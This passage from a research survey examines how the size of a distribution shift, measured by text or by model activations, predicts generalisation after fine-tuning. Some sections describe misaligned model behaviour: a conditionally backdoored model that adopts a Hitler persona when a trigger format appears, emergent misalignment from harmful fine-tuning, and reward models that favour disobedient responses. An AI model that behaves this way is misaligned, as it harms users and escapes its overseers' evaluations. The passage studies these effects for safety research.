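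In a more worrying case, described in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model on harmless data plus a small number of examples written in the persona of Hitler, all in a particular format. The model behaved normally in most contexts but adopted the persona when that format appeared. A scale based on the amount of changed text would place prompts with and without the format close together. A researcher who tested only prompts without the format would probably conclude that the model was fine, however many topics those prompts covered.

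Fine-tuning can even hurt a model's performance on tests that share the training data's format. After training on multiple-choice survey questions, Jo's model did worse on nearly all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its free-form answers didn't noticeably change. Another copy, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Jo suggests that training on answer letters interfered with how the first model interpreted the letters in other tests, but calls the explanations inconclusive.

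### Training on short texts and testing on long ones

Length is the easiest of these properties to grade, because dividing the test length by the longest training length gives a number that everyone can check. Studies of "length generalisation" use very different ratios:

- 1.25 or more: *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) includes a setting in which models train on sequences of 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) and face sequences of at least 5,000.
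- 2: *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tests models on sequences twice as long as any in training.
- 512: *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) reports on a model that trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and faced strings of 20,480.

The last of these fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 strings of brackets, using three random seeds. Accuracy was high at the training lengths and close to 50% at length 20,480. The strings use 30 kinds of bracket nested at most five deep, so longer strings don't have deeper nesting, and the split isolates length better than most.

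In the experiments that tested models at twice the training length, the models failed completely at a much smaller ratio. In one set of results, models trained only on final outcomes scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on accuracy rescaled so that 0 means guessing, even when the longest training sequences had only five elements. A ratio of 2 is therefore not a mild shift in every task. The Fast-Slow paper also cites work in which performance does not fall steadily as length increases, because models use shortcuts or react to a symbol's position.

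Longer problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and a problem counts as solved only if every step is right. The model will solve about 96% of problems with 40 steps but only about 37% of problems with 1,000 steps, even though its accuracy on each step is the same.

The length of test prompts can change a result that is meant to measure something else. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines a disagreement over whether mixing harmless data into harmful fine-tuning data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from how misalignment was tested. The standard benchmark uses short prompts, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two studies of the same remedy could therefore report different results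 because one used longer prompts.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A difficulty split requires a way of deciding which questions are hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They fitted a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each language model j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i:

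P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty, β, equals the model's ability. Each extra unit of β divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so a given difference in β always changes the odds by the same factor.

Kordi and colleagues did this separately for six benchmarks and divided each into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. Then they compared each fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other nine bins with its accuracy before fine-tuning.

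The gains were generally largest in bins close to the training bin, shrank with distance, and sometimes became losses. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

This is stronger evidence than most studies offer that a larger shift does more harm. It covers ten ordered difficulty levels instead of two or three, and the order comes from the results of thousands of models instead of from the fine-tuning experiment. Comparing each model with its own earlier score also removes much of the effect of harder questions, although the easiest bins leave little room for improvement.

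The pattern did not hold on every benchmark. On ARC (school science questions), fine-tuning barely helped at any distance. On GSM8K (primary-school mathematics problems), training on one level helped the Qwen models moderately on other levels but mostly did not help the Llama models. The smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per bin, and the researchers used a single random seed. Bins of equal size also discard the distances that the Rasch model provides, since neighbouring bins may be close together or far apart in β.

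Ranking the questions by a human measure of difficulty would have produced a very different order. Kordi and colleagues compared β with school grade, answer length, number of reasoning steps and expert ratings, and found mostly weak correlations. Answer length correlated positively with β on the MATH benchmark (0.56) but negatively on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and β was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH.

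This may explain a conflict with earlier work. In 2024, Hase and colleagues, relying partly on human measures of difficulty, found that training on easy data was often about as good as training on hard data, even for hard test questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that questions people find hard can include many that are easy for models, so the "easy" and "hard" sets overlap in difficulty for the model. A shift that is large by human measures would then be small for the model.

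### Choosing shifts because models fail on them

Clymer, Baker and colleagues built 69 shifts in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023) to test how reward models generalise. They were concerned about requests too difficult for people to judge the answers reliably, where a reward model has to generalise from easier cases. Their reward models chose which of two responses better followed an instruction, so guessing would score 50%.

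The 69 shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain "extreme" shifts, which are meant only to be large:

- Skill: from Python programming to US history, for example.
- Response quality: from comparing bad answers to comparing better ones.
- Difficulty: from instructions that many English speakers could evaluate to instructions that few could.
- Similarity to pretraining text: from ordinary Python to Python with altered syntax.
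- Encoding: from English to Spanish, or to words separated by commas.
- Context: from answering history questions to writing a fictional character who answers them.

The other two categories contain "probing" shifts designed to expose particular failures. "Unwanted personas" tests whether the reward model scores responses higher when they show human biases or motives. "Spurious cues" tests whether it relies on a feature, such as short length, that happened to go with good answers in training.

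The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a very old Meta model. It did well on many extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, for example, it chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. However, the probing shifts showed that it had not learned to recognise instruction following. When an instruction offered the responder $100 to disobey it, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

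Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favor personas that resemble internet text. On 70% of test examples, the reward models chose the response to which the original language model assigned the higher probability, while their average accuracy was only 66%. Clymer and colleagues couldn't establish why. If the reward models had learned in training that probable text is good, their mistakes should have overlapped most with the language model's where that rule worked best on the training data, but this relationship was weak.

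For the final benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 diverse shifts on which standard fine-tuning generalised badly. This is a reasonable way to make a hard benchmark, but it is circular as a measure of shift size, because a shift on which fine-tuning generalised well would not have been included.

Selecting for failure can also pick up flawed data. One of the 15 shifts goes from mathematics to predicting which comment on a Reddit debating forum received more votes. A student who checked a sample of that dataset agreed with only 61% of the labels, compared with about 94% across all seven datasets in the audit. A low score on that dataset may therefore have little to do with its distance from mathematics.

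The selection also favours alternatives to standard fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning with Mass Mean Shift, which classifies responses by a direction in the model's internal states. They measured each method's gain over the original model as a share of the accuracy the model could reach if trained on the test distribution.

| Shifts | Standard fine-tuning | Mass Mean Shift |
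|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 7% | 7% |
| Probing | 9% | 14% |
| The selected 15 | 4% | 12% |

Mass Mean Shift has its largest lead on the 15 selected shifts, but the selection alone would produce some of that lead. A reader who assumed these were the largest shifts would conclude that its advantage grows with shift size.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a graded test that avoids this problem. They kept the test set fixed and replaced 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution. For most of the shifts they tried, six examples were enough to completely change how the model generalised. In one exception, the better response was always shorter in the original training data and always longer in the test data. The model still chose wrongly when the longer response was better in 10% of its training examples.

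## Measuring distance between the texts themselves

A ranking by judgement depends on who is judging, and holding out one attribute works only when nothing else changes. Computing a distance from the two sets of texts avoids both problems, because everyone who runs the same program on the same prompts gets the same number, however many attributes differ. The calculation doesn't use model scores, so researchers can order their test sets before they know how a model did on them. Kirk and colleagues, for example, could have computed how far AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions were from the training instructions, instead of relying on how hard the tests looked.

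A computed distance also makes large numbers of comparisons practical. Nobody could reliably rank by eye the 192 pairings of real user prompts in Seegmiller and Preum's study. A company that runs a chatbot could compute the distance every week and notice that its users' requests had drifted, without deciding in advance what kind of drift to look for.

The trouble is that there are many ways to compute the distance, and they respond to different things.

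### Averages, clusters, surprise and shared wording

**Cosine distance between average embeddings** is the simplest. A text encoder turns each text into a list of numbers (its embedding), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers average the embeddings of the training prompts to get a vector a, average those of the test prompts to get b, and compare the directions of the two:

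cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the averages point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. However, averaging discards the spread of the texts. Suppose half of the training prompts have the embedding (1, 0), half have (0, 1), and all the test prompts have (0.7, 0.7). The distance is then 0, although no test prompt is like any training prompt.

**MAUVE** compares whole distributions. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to measure how far machine-written text is from human text, but it works for any two sets of texts:

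1. Embed every text in both sets.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters, and count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
3. Blend the histograms in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculate how far P and Q each are from the blend. The measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for P is the sum of P · log(P/R) over the clusters.
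4. Convert each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c · KL), where c is a constant that the researcher chooses. Plot the resulting pairs of numbers for all values of λ, and take the area under the curve.

A MAUVE score of 1 means the histograms are identical, and a score near 0 means a large shift. MAUVE has to blend the histograms because the KL divergence from P to Q is infinite if P has texts in a cluster where Q has none.

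The constant c strongly affects the MAUVE score. If two sets have no clusters in common, the formula gives 0.5 when c is 1 and about 0.004 when c is 5. MAUVE scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same settings.

**Perplexity** uses a language model instead of an encoder. Researchers fine-tune the model on the training prompts, then see how much probability it gives to each token of the test prompts:

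perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity means a larger shift. But perplexity doesn't measure how much of the training data the test set covers. A test set that repeated the most typical training prompt a thousand times would have a very low perplexity despite covering almost none of the training data.

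**N-gram overlap** counts the runs of n words that two sets share. A common version is BLEU, a machine translation score. It combines the shares of one- to four-word runs in one set that also occur in the other, and penalises texts that are too short. Higher BLEU means a smaller shift. One weakness is that it treats a paraphrase in entirely new words as distant.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

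Researchers can also measure a shift by how easily a program tells the two sets apart. The procedure in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) is to label the training texts 0 and the test texts 1, train a classifier on part of this pooled data, and measure its error rate ε on the rest. The error rate then gives the "proxy A-distance":

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

| Classifier's error rate | Proxy A-distance |
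|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than guessing) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0 (perfect separation) | 2 |

With this measure, nobody has to guess how the sets differ, because the classifier learns whatever separates them. But the difference it finds may not matter. If every test prompt ended with "Thanks!" and no training prompt did, the distance would be 2, even if the model under study answered both sets equally well.

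The scale also has a ceiling of 2. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that small fine-tuned classifiers could separate human-written from machine-written text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, if their training data matched the test data. Classifiers this accurate would put many different shifts close to 2 and couldn't rank them.

A weaker classifier, such as a linear one, can be more informative because it makes enough mistakes that shifts of different sizes get different distances.

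### A ceiling on error

The proxy A-distance comes from a theory of when a classifier trained in one domain will work in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every classifier h of a given type, such as linear classifiers. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, it is:

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

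S is the training ("source") domain and T is the test ("target") domain. Two classifiers of the given type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of the errors in S and T that any single classifier of this type could achieve.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error.

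1. In T, h can be wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of d, h and h* disagree in T at most ½ d more often than they do in S.
3. In S, they can disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus as often as h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the errors of h* in the two domains sum to λ.

Like Chen and Xia's bound, this is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that error rises with distance. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5% and λ is 2%. The bound is 27% for a test set at d = 0.4 and 87% for one at d = 1.6. The second bound is too high to be useful, since random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time. The classifier could have 20% error on the nearer set and 10% on the further one without violating either bound.

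The actual error can be far below the ceiling because d depends on the worst pair of classifiers and may reflect large differences in features that h doesn't use. A model can also fail when the distance is zero if λ is large. This happens when the same inputs need different answers in the two domains, as with "it doesn't run" in reviews of software and mascara.

Ben-David and colleagues also tested their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers on reviews of other products, such as books, and measured how well the classifiers could tell positive from negative reviews of clothing. The error was higher when the source domain was further from clothing. λ was small enough to ignore, since a single classifier could learn which words express praise or complaint about any product.

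They warn that the bound isn't a numerical estimate of the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½. The error of a trained classifier also gives only a lower limit on d, whereas the bound needs an upper limit, so putting the proxy A-distance into the formula doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the error.

### Does distance predict the drop?

Theory doesn't guarantee that performance falls with distance, but distance can help predict drops in practice. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures as predictors of performance drops in 130 domain changes, over three standard language-processing tasks. Measures based on modern embeddings of words in context predicted the drops best, but older measures based on word frequencies were still reliable.

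*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) is less encouraging. It reports how well the difference in word frequencies between two domains predicted the drop in a fine-tuned model's score. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. These are the rank correlations for three of the seven tasks:

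| Task | Drop from the source-domain score | Drop relative to a model trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Distance predicted the drop fairly well for sentiment analysis and hardly at all for question answering, partly because the average drop for question answering was only 0.6 points, which left little to predict. The correlations are higher in the right-hand column because comparing with a model trained on the target data removes much of the effect of harder tests.

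Distance is even less useful for predicting which training method will do better. *UDALM* (2021) reports experiments with BERT, a small, older language model, on 12 pairings of Amazon review domains. The most accurate method barely reduced the proxy A-distance between the domains. Another method, which trained BERT to make the two domains indistinguishable in its internal states, reduced the distance more but did worse than training on the source domain alone.

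These results are compatible with those of Ben-David and colleagues, because that work compared several source domains, while the BERT experiments compared several methods on the same domains. The dispute over SFT and RLHF is also about methods. The BERT experiments computed distance from each trained model's internal states, so the same two domains could be close under one method and far apart under another. A study of how SFT and RLHF perform as the shift grows should compute the distance once, from the texts, and use it for both methods.

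### Real prompts over time, between users and between places

Seegmiller and Preum call their framework for comparing WildChat prompts LENS. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 27 training sets each, which makes 81 models, and divided the English prompts in three ways:

- **By time (64 pairings).** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months, trained on everything up to one month and tested on a later one.
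- **By user group (56 pairings).** They formed eight groups according to how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
- **By place (72 pairings).** They used nine cities and states, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

For each pairing, they took 1,000 prompts from each side and computed MAUVE, BLEU, perplexity and their own Δ-score. The Δ-score estimates how often a random test prompt represents the training set better than a random training prompt does, so 0.5 means no shift. They also measured 72 random pairs of samples as a baseline, and used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of another model trained on target data.

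| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |

(The perplexities must be on some other scale, since the formula can't give a value below 1.)

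The shift is largest for place, then time, then user group on all four measures. The loss rates don't follow this order. Models tested on a new user group lost twice as often as models tested on a later month, although the measured shift was smaller. New user groups and new places led to almost the same loss rate, although their average MAUVE scores were 0.61 and 0.05.

Perplexity was nearly the same for the splits and the baseline, and prompts from a new user group had slightly lower perplexity than random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts had high perplexity.

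Within a single split, distance predicts the loss rate better. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. In the split by place, Tokyo and California were unusually close, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of the time instead of the usual 88%.

But the time split also had an average MAUVE score of 0.54, and models lost only 44% of the time there, so loss rates differed widely at the same measured distance.

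Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of rival. The rival for a new user group or place was trained only on prompts from that group or place, while the rival for a later month was trained on all months up to and including that one. When a model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from month 7, about half of its rival's training prompts also came from months 0 to 3, and only about an eighth came from month 7. With so much shared training data, one would expect closer contests even if the shift were just as harmful. MAUVE, however, compared the training prompts with month 7 alone. The loss rates are therefore not comparable across the three splits, and LENS can't show whether a new user group is a bigger problem than a few months' delay.

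The 2% win rate on new user groups is also surprisingly low for two copies of the same base model. Better training answers in some groups can't explain it, because every group served as both the training group and the target. One possible explanation is that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, a pattern Seegmiller and Preum found when they read a small sample of prompts. They removed exact duplicates, but a rival trained on some of a user's templated prompts could still have been tested on near-copies of them. If this was common, the loss rates partly measure exposure to a few users' templates.

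### Grading individual test examples

LENS gives each test set a single distance. Researchers can also measure each example's distance and sort a dataset from near to far, which gives a graded series without mixing data sources.

In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) compared Wikipedia passages that people had edited over the years with the models' pretraining data, rather than with fine-tuning data. They used models with public training data so they could find the Wikipedia text on the same subject that each model had seen in pretraining. They computed the cosine similarity between each edited passage and that text, and sorted the passages into ten bins.

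Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, OLMo-2-7B scored 71.1% in the most similar bin and 12.5% in the bin for similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The overall decline also appeared with three other text encoders.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the heavily edited passages were harder. Human annotators answered questions from every bin in four of the datasets, and their accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity fell. This is better evidence than most studies offer that distance, or something closely tied to it, causes the models' decline.

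A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is well below the 50% or so expected from guessing because the researchers removed every question that the model could answer without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and gave its usual answer would get almost all of the remaining questions wrong. The low score therefore suggests that the model made less use of passages that had drifted far from what it had seen. The score may also be imprecise, because 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so the bin may contain very few questions.

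How much accuracy fell with distance also depended on the task. The average slope of accuracy against similarity was about 84 on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, but about 24 on HotpotQA, where it has to combine facts from several passages.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, used a sliding window instead of separate bins, with fine-tuning data as the reference point. They fine-tuned BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, using only the fiction section of a dataset called MNLI. They then took these steps:

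1. Average the embeddings of the fiction examples to find the centre of the training data.
2. Sort the examples in another genre by their cosine similarity to this centre.
3. Move a window of 10,000 examples from the most similar to the least similar, and measure BERT's error in each position.

The error rose with distance for government documents, telephone conversations and the "slate" genre, but stayed within a narrow range for travel writing. For SNLI, the dataset of photo captions, the test used windows of 20,000 examples, and the error fell, rose and fell again as the examples got further away. A researcher who compared only two points on the SNLI curve could report either a rise or a fall.

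Deng and colleagues judged SNLI to be a larger shift than the other genres, but they did not measure the difference. Neighbouring windows can also share many examples, and the researchers smoothed the curves, so the points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Their theory gives a reason to doubt the centre as a reference point. They analysed a simplified model with one attention layer, the component that determines which parts of a prompt affect the answer. When an input points in exactly the direction of the average training feature, the model spreads its attention evenly over all the features and does no better than guessing. Yet this input would have the highest possible cosine similarity to the centre. Measuring distance to the nearest training examples would at least show that none of them was like it.

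### Do political leanings fade with distance?

The studies so far mostly measure whether a model stays accurate or helpful. Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions, and when it does, a small effect on distant prompts may be desirable.

In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, an abstract from ICML 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that can reveal gender bias. The shift in ideology got smaller with semantic distance from the training data, but the training still affected results on the gender-bias task.

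The format of the training material also made a difference. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on practical tasks did not. Fine-tuning on conversations therefore had broader effects than fine-tuning on documents, but the subjects also differed, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

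Other experiments found broad effects on subjects with little obvious connection to the training data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. The model's views shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Putting a few of the same examples in a prompt showed which way its views would shift, but fine-tuning made them more extreme.

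This is consistent with the finding that leanings fade, because an effect can weaken with distance and still appear on distant topics. But it shows why a text encoder may be a poor guide to how far an effect spreads. Questions about taxes and music share few words and little subject matter, while people's answers to both may correlate with a political identity that the model learned in pretraining. Embeddings of written descriptions have also been poor predictors of how trained values transfer.

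*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used training data even further from politics. Terry fine-tuned one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting from stereotypes about the teams' fans that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the base model's, but usually to similar positions, with no clear liberal or conservative bias. A text distance between sports and politics wouldn't have predicted this result.

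## Measuring distance inside the model

A text encoder may group texts differently from the model under study. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Fine-tuning changes what the model does with the activations that the training prompts produce, so it should have the largest effect on other prompts that produce similar activations, whether or not they look similar to a reader. If so, the distance to measure is activation distance, which is how far apart two prompts' activations are in the model under study.

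*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that internal states matter. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on the same statements about cities, such as the distance between two cities, and varied only the random seeds. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that join cities. Each training example used cities from only one of two groups, the Americas or the rest of the world, and the OOD test mixed the groups.

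Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had almost the same pretraining loss. Text distance can't explain this range, because every model had the same training and test texts. Yang and Park also trained two of the worst models to copy the activations of one of the best, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. When they were trained to copy its outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at about 7%. The task is artificial, but copying activations from deep layers also raised out-of-distribution accuracy in Pythia-160M, a small real language model, from 25.6% to 40.3%.

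Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained models on arbitrary labels that followed an unstated rule based on something the models already knew. Paris, for example, was labeled "crab" because it is in Europe, and the test was whether the model would also label Munich "crab". Across 70 such tasks, success within each of eleven models correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear classifier could read the underlying fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Whether the model could state the fact when asked was a weaker predictor. Paris and Munich can therefore be far apart for the purposes of fine-tuning even if the model correctly says that both are in Europe.

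### From activations to harmful answers

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used activation distance to predict where emergent misalignment would appear. They fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They tried 12 of the possible combinations, which they call settings, and did the following for each:

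1. Run the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, on the training prompts. Record the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each prompt.
2. Average these activations to get the centre of the training data, μ.
3. Run the original model on the test prompts and record the activations h in the same way. The distance of each test prompt is 1 − cos(h, μ).
4. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data and have it answer the test prompts. GPT-5.4 rates each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
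5. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into bins of at most 20, and correlate distance with the average rating across the bins.

The test set contained 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Li and colleagues started with 2,000 prompts and kept those that a small model given evil instructions answered harmfully. They filtered the prompts because some, such as simple translation requests, leave little room for harm.

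The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. A correlation of −1 would mean that answers always became less harmful as distance increased. As a control, the researchers rated the original models' answers to the same prompts. That correlation was −0.07, so prompts nearer the training data had little tendency to draw more harmful answers before fine-tuning.

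Because these distances are measured in the original model, they can be computed before any fine-tuning and are the same for every training method that starts from that model. This is also the main advantage of text distances.

### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. They rewrote medical questions as requests to complete a program, with the bad advice in the code, and did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Conversely, they rewrote the insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. Across the models and datasets, the code format produced less misalignment than the advice format, by an average of 52.5%.

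A topic label would put both versions of the medical data at the same distance from any test question. In the model's activations, the code versions were much further from the advice datasets, which is consistent with their smaller effect on ordinary questions.

Format also seemed to affect what the models learned more than topic did. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model's activations, which researchers can add or remove to produce more or fewer misaligned answers. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and unpopular tastes, two unrelated subjects, had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The directions from medical advice and the same medical advice in code had a similarity of only 0.46. In an Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised the misalignment rate from 4.5%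 to 15.3%.

Part of the 52.5% fall may come from how the benchmark scores answers. It counts only answers that are both misaligned and coherent, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* notes that models fine-tuned on insecure code give more code-like answers to unrelated questions. If the judge rated a harmful answer in code as incoherent, the model would look safer than it was.

### How much the correlation can show

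The correlation of −0.73 is between averages over groups of prompts, and the correlation across single prompts could be much weaker. If the relationship is linear and the noise in different prompts is independent, a correlation of about −0.22 across single prompts would produce one of −0.72 across bins of 20. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation in harmfulness from prompt to prompt. This matters less for ranking test sets, which are also groups of prompts, than for predicting how a model will answer a particular user.

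The researchers also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, which makes the result look stronger. The negative correlation appeared in many layers, so it wasn't caused by choosing the best one. However, someone who wants to order test sets before training has no harmfulness ratings to use in choosing a layer.

The judge is another source of error. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, and its agreement with two other judge models was about the same. Random errors in the ratings would weaken their correlation with distance, so the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one. A consistent bias would be worse because it could produce a correlation by itself, for example if the judge gave lower ratings to answers to certain kinds of prompt and those prompts happened to lie near the training data.

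For all three advice datasets, the prompts near the training data tended to be more open-ended. A model has more freedom to be harmful when asked what someone should do with their life than when asked for a sentence in French. The advice datasets supply eight of the 12 settings. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between distance and open-endedness, so the four insecure-code settings are better evidence.

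For those four, they ran a further comparison on all 2,000 prompts. They took models without harmful fine-tuning and either told them to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. If distance merely picked out prompts that invite harm, one would expect it to predict harmfulness in these models too. The rank correlations between distance and harmfulness were:

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
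|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |

On average, only fine-tuning produces the trend, as Li and colleagues conclude, but the Olmo model that was told to be evil shows it as strongly as the fine-tuned one. For Olmo, the prompts near the insecure code may just be ones that draw the worst answers from any malicious model. Of the four results, Gemma's is the most convincing evidence that fine-tuning produces the trend, because fine-tuning reversed a strong positive correlation.

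The choice of formula matters most for Gemma. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two activations, while straight-line distance also depends on their lengths. Gemma's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied a lot in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. Longer activations went with more harmful answers, and with straight-line distance the correlation for the insecure-code model changed sign, so a researcher using it would have reported that emergent misalignment gets worse further from the training data.

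#### Small changes to a prompt

Activation distance also failed when the prompts differed only slightly. Li and colleagues took eight standard test questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end, in 200 different ways. The added tokens didn't change the meaning of the questions, but they greatly changed the answers. Ratings for versions of the same question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

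Activation distance hardly predicted which versions of a request would be worst. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for random tokens and from −0.23 to +0.07 for paraphrases. Activation distance may therefore be reasonable for ordering test sets about different things, but the evidence doesn't support using it to order rewordings of the same request.

The researchers got better predictions by fitting a direction v in the original model's activations to the harmfulness ratings of the 822 prompts. They then scored each new prompt's activation x by its position along that direction:

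score = (x − μ) · v

These scores correlated with harmfulness at 0.33 to 0.75 for random tokens and paraphrases. But fitting v requires ratings from a model that has already had the harmful training, so ordering test sets this way would mean ordering them partly by the outcome.

### Predicting single questions

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports predictions for individual questions instead of grouping them into bins. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning and measured how strongly they pointed along each of 150 random directions. They used these 150 numbers in a regression to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning, and checked the predictions on questions not used to fit the regression.

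The regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. Its typical error was about 3 to 8 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the error from guessing the average for every question. Each score was an average over at least 50 answers, which removes much of the noise in a single answer.

This shows that the activations contain information about where harm will appear, but it doesn't show that the information is distance from the training data. The regression could have learned only that some questions are riskier than others. Some evidence supports this, since the scores of pretrained models, which had no instruction training or harmful fine-tuning, correlated at about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models.

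A second experiment in the same work comes closer to testing distance. The researchers found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, then calculated how much of each test question's activation lay along those directions. This overlap reflects the spread of the training data, which an average does not. The researchers also recorded how each question's activations changed during fine-tuning.

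Questions with more overlap changed more like the training prompts did. In the middle layer, at the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for random directions. This is expected if fine-tuning carries over to prompts that share internal states with the training data.

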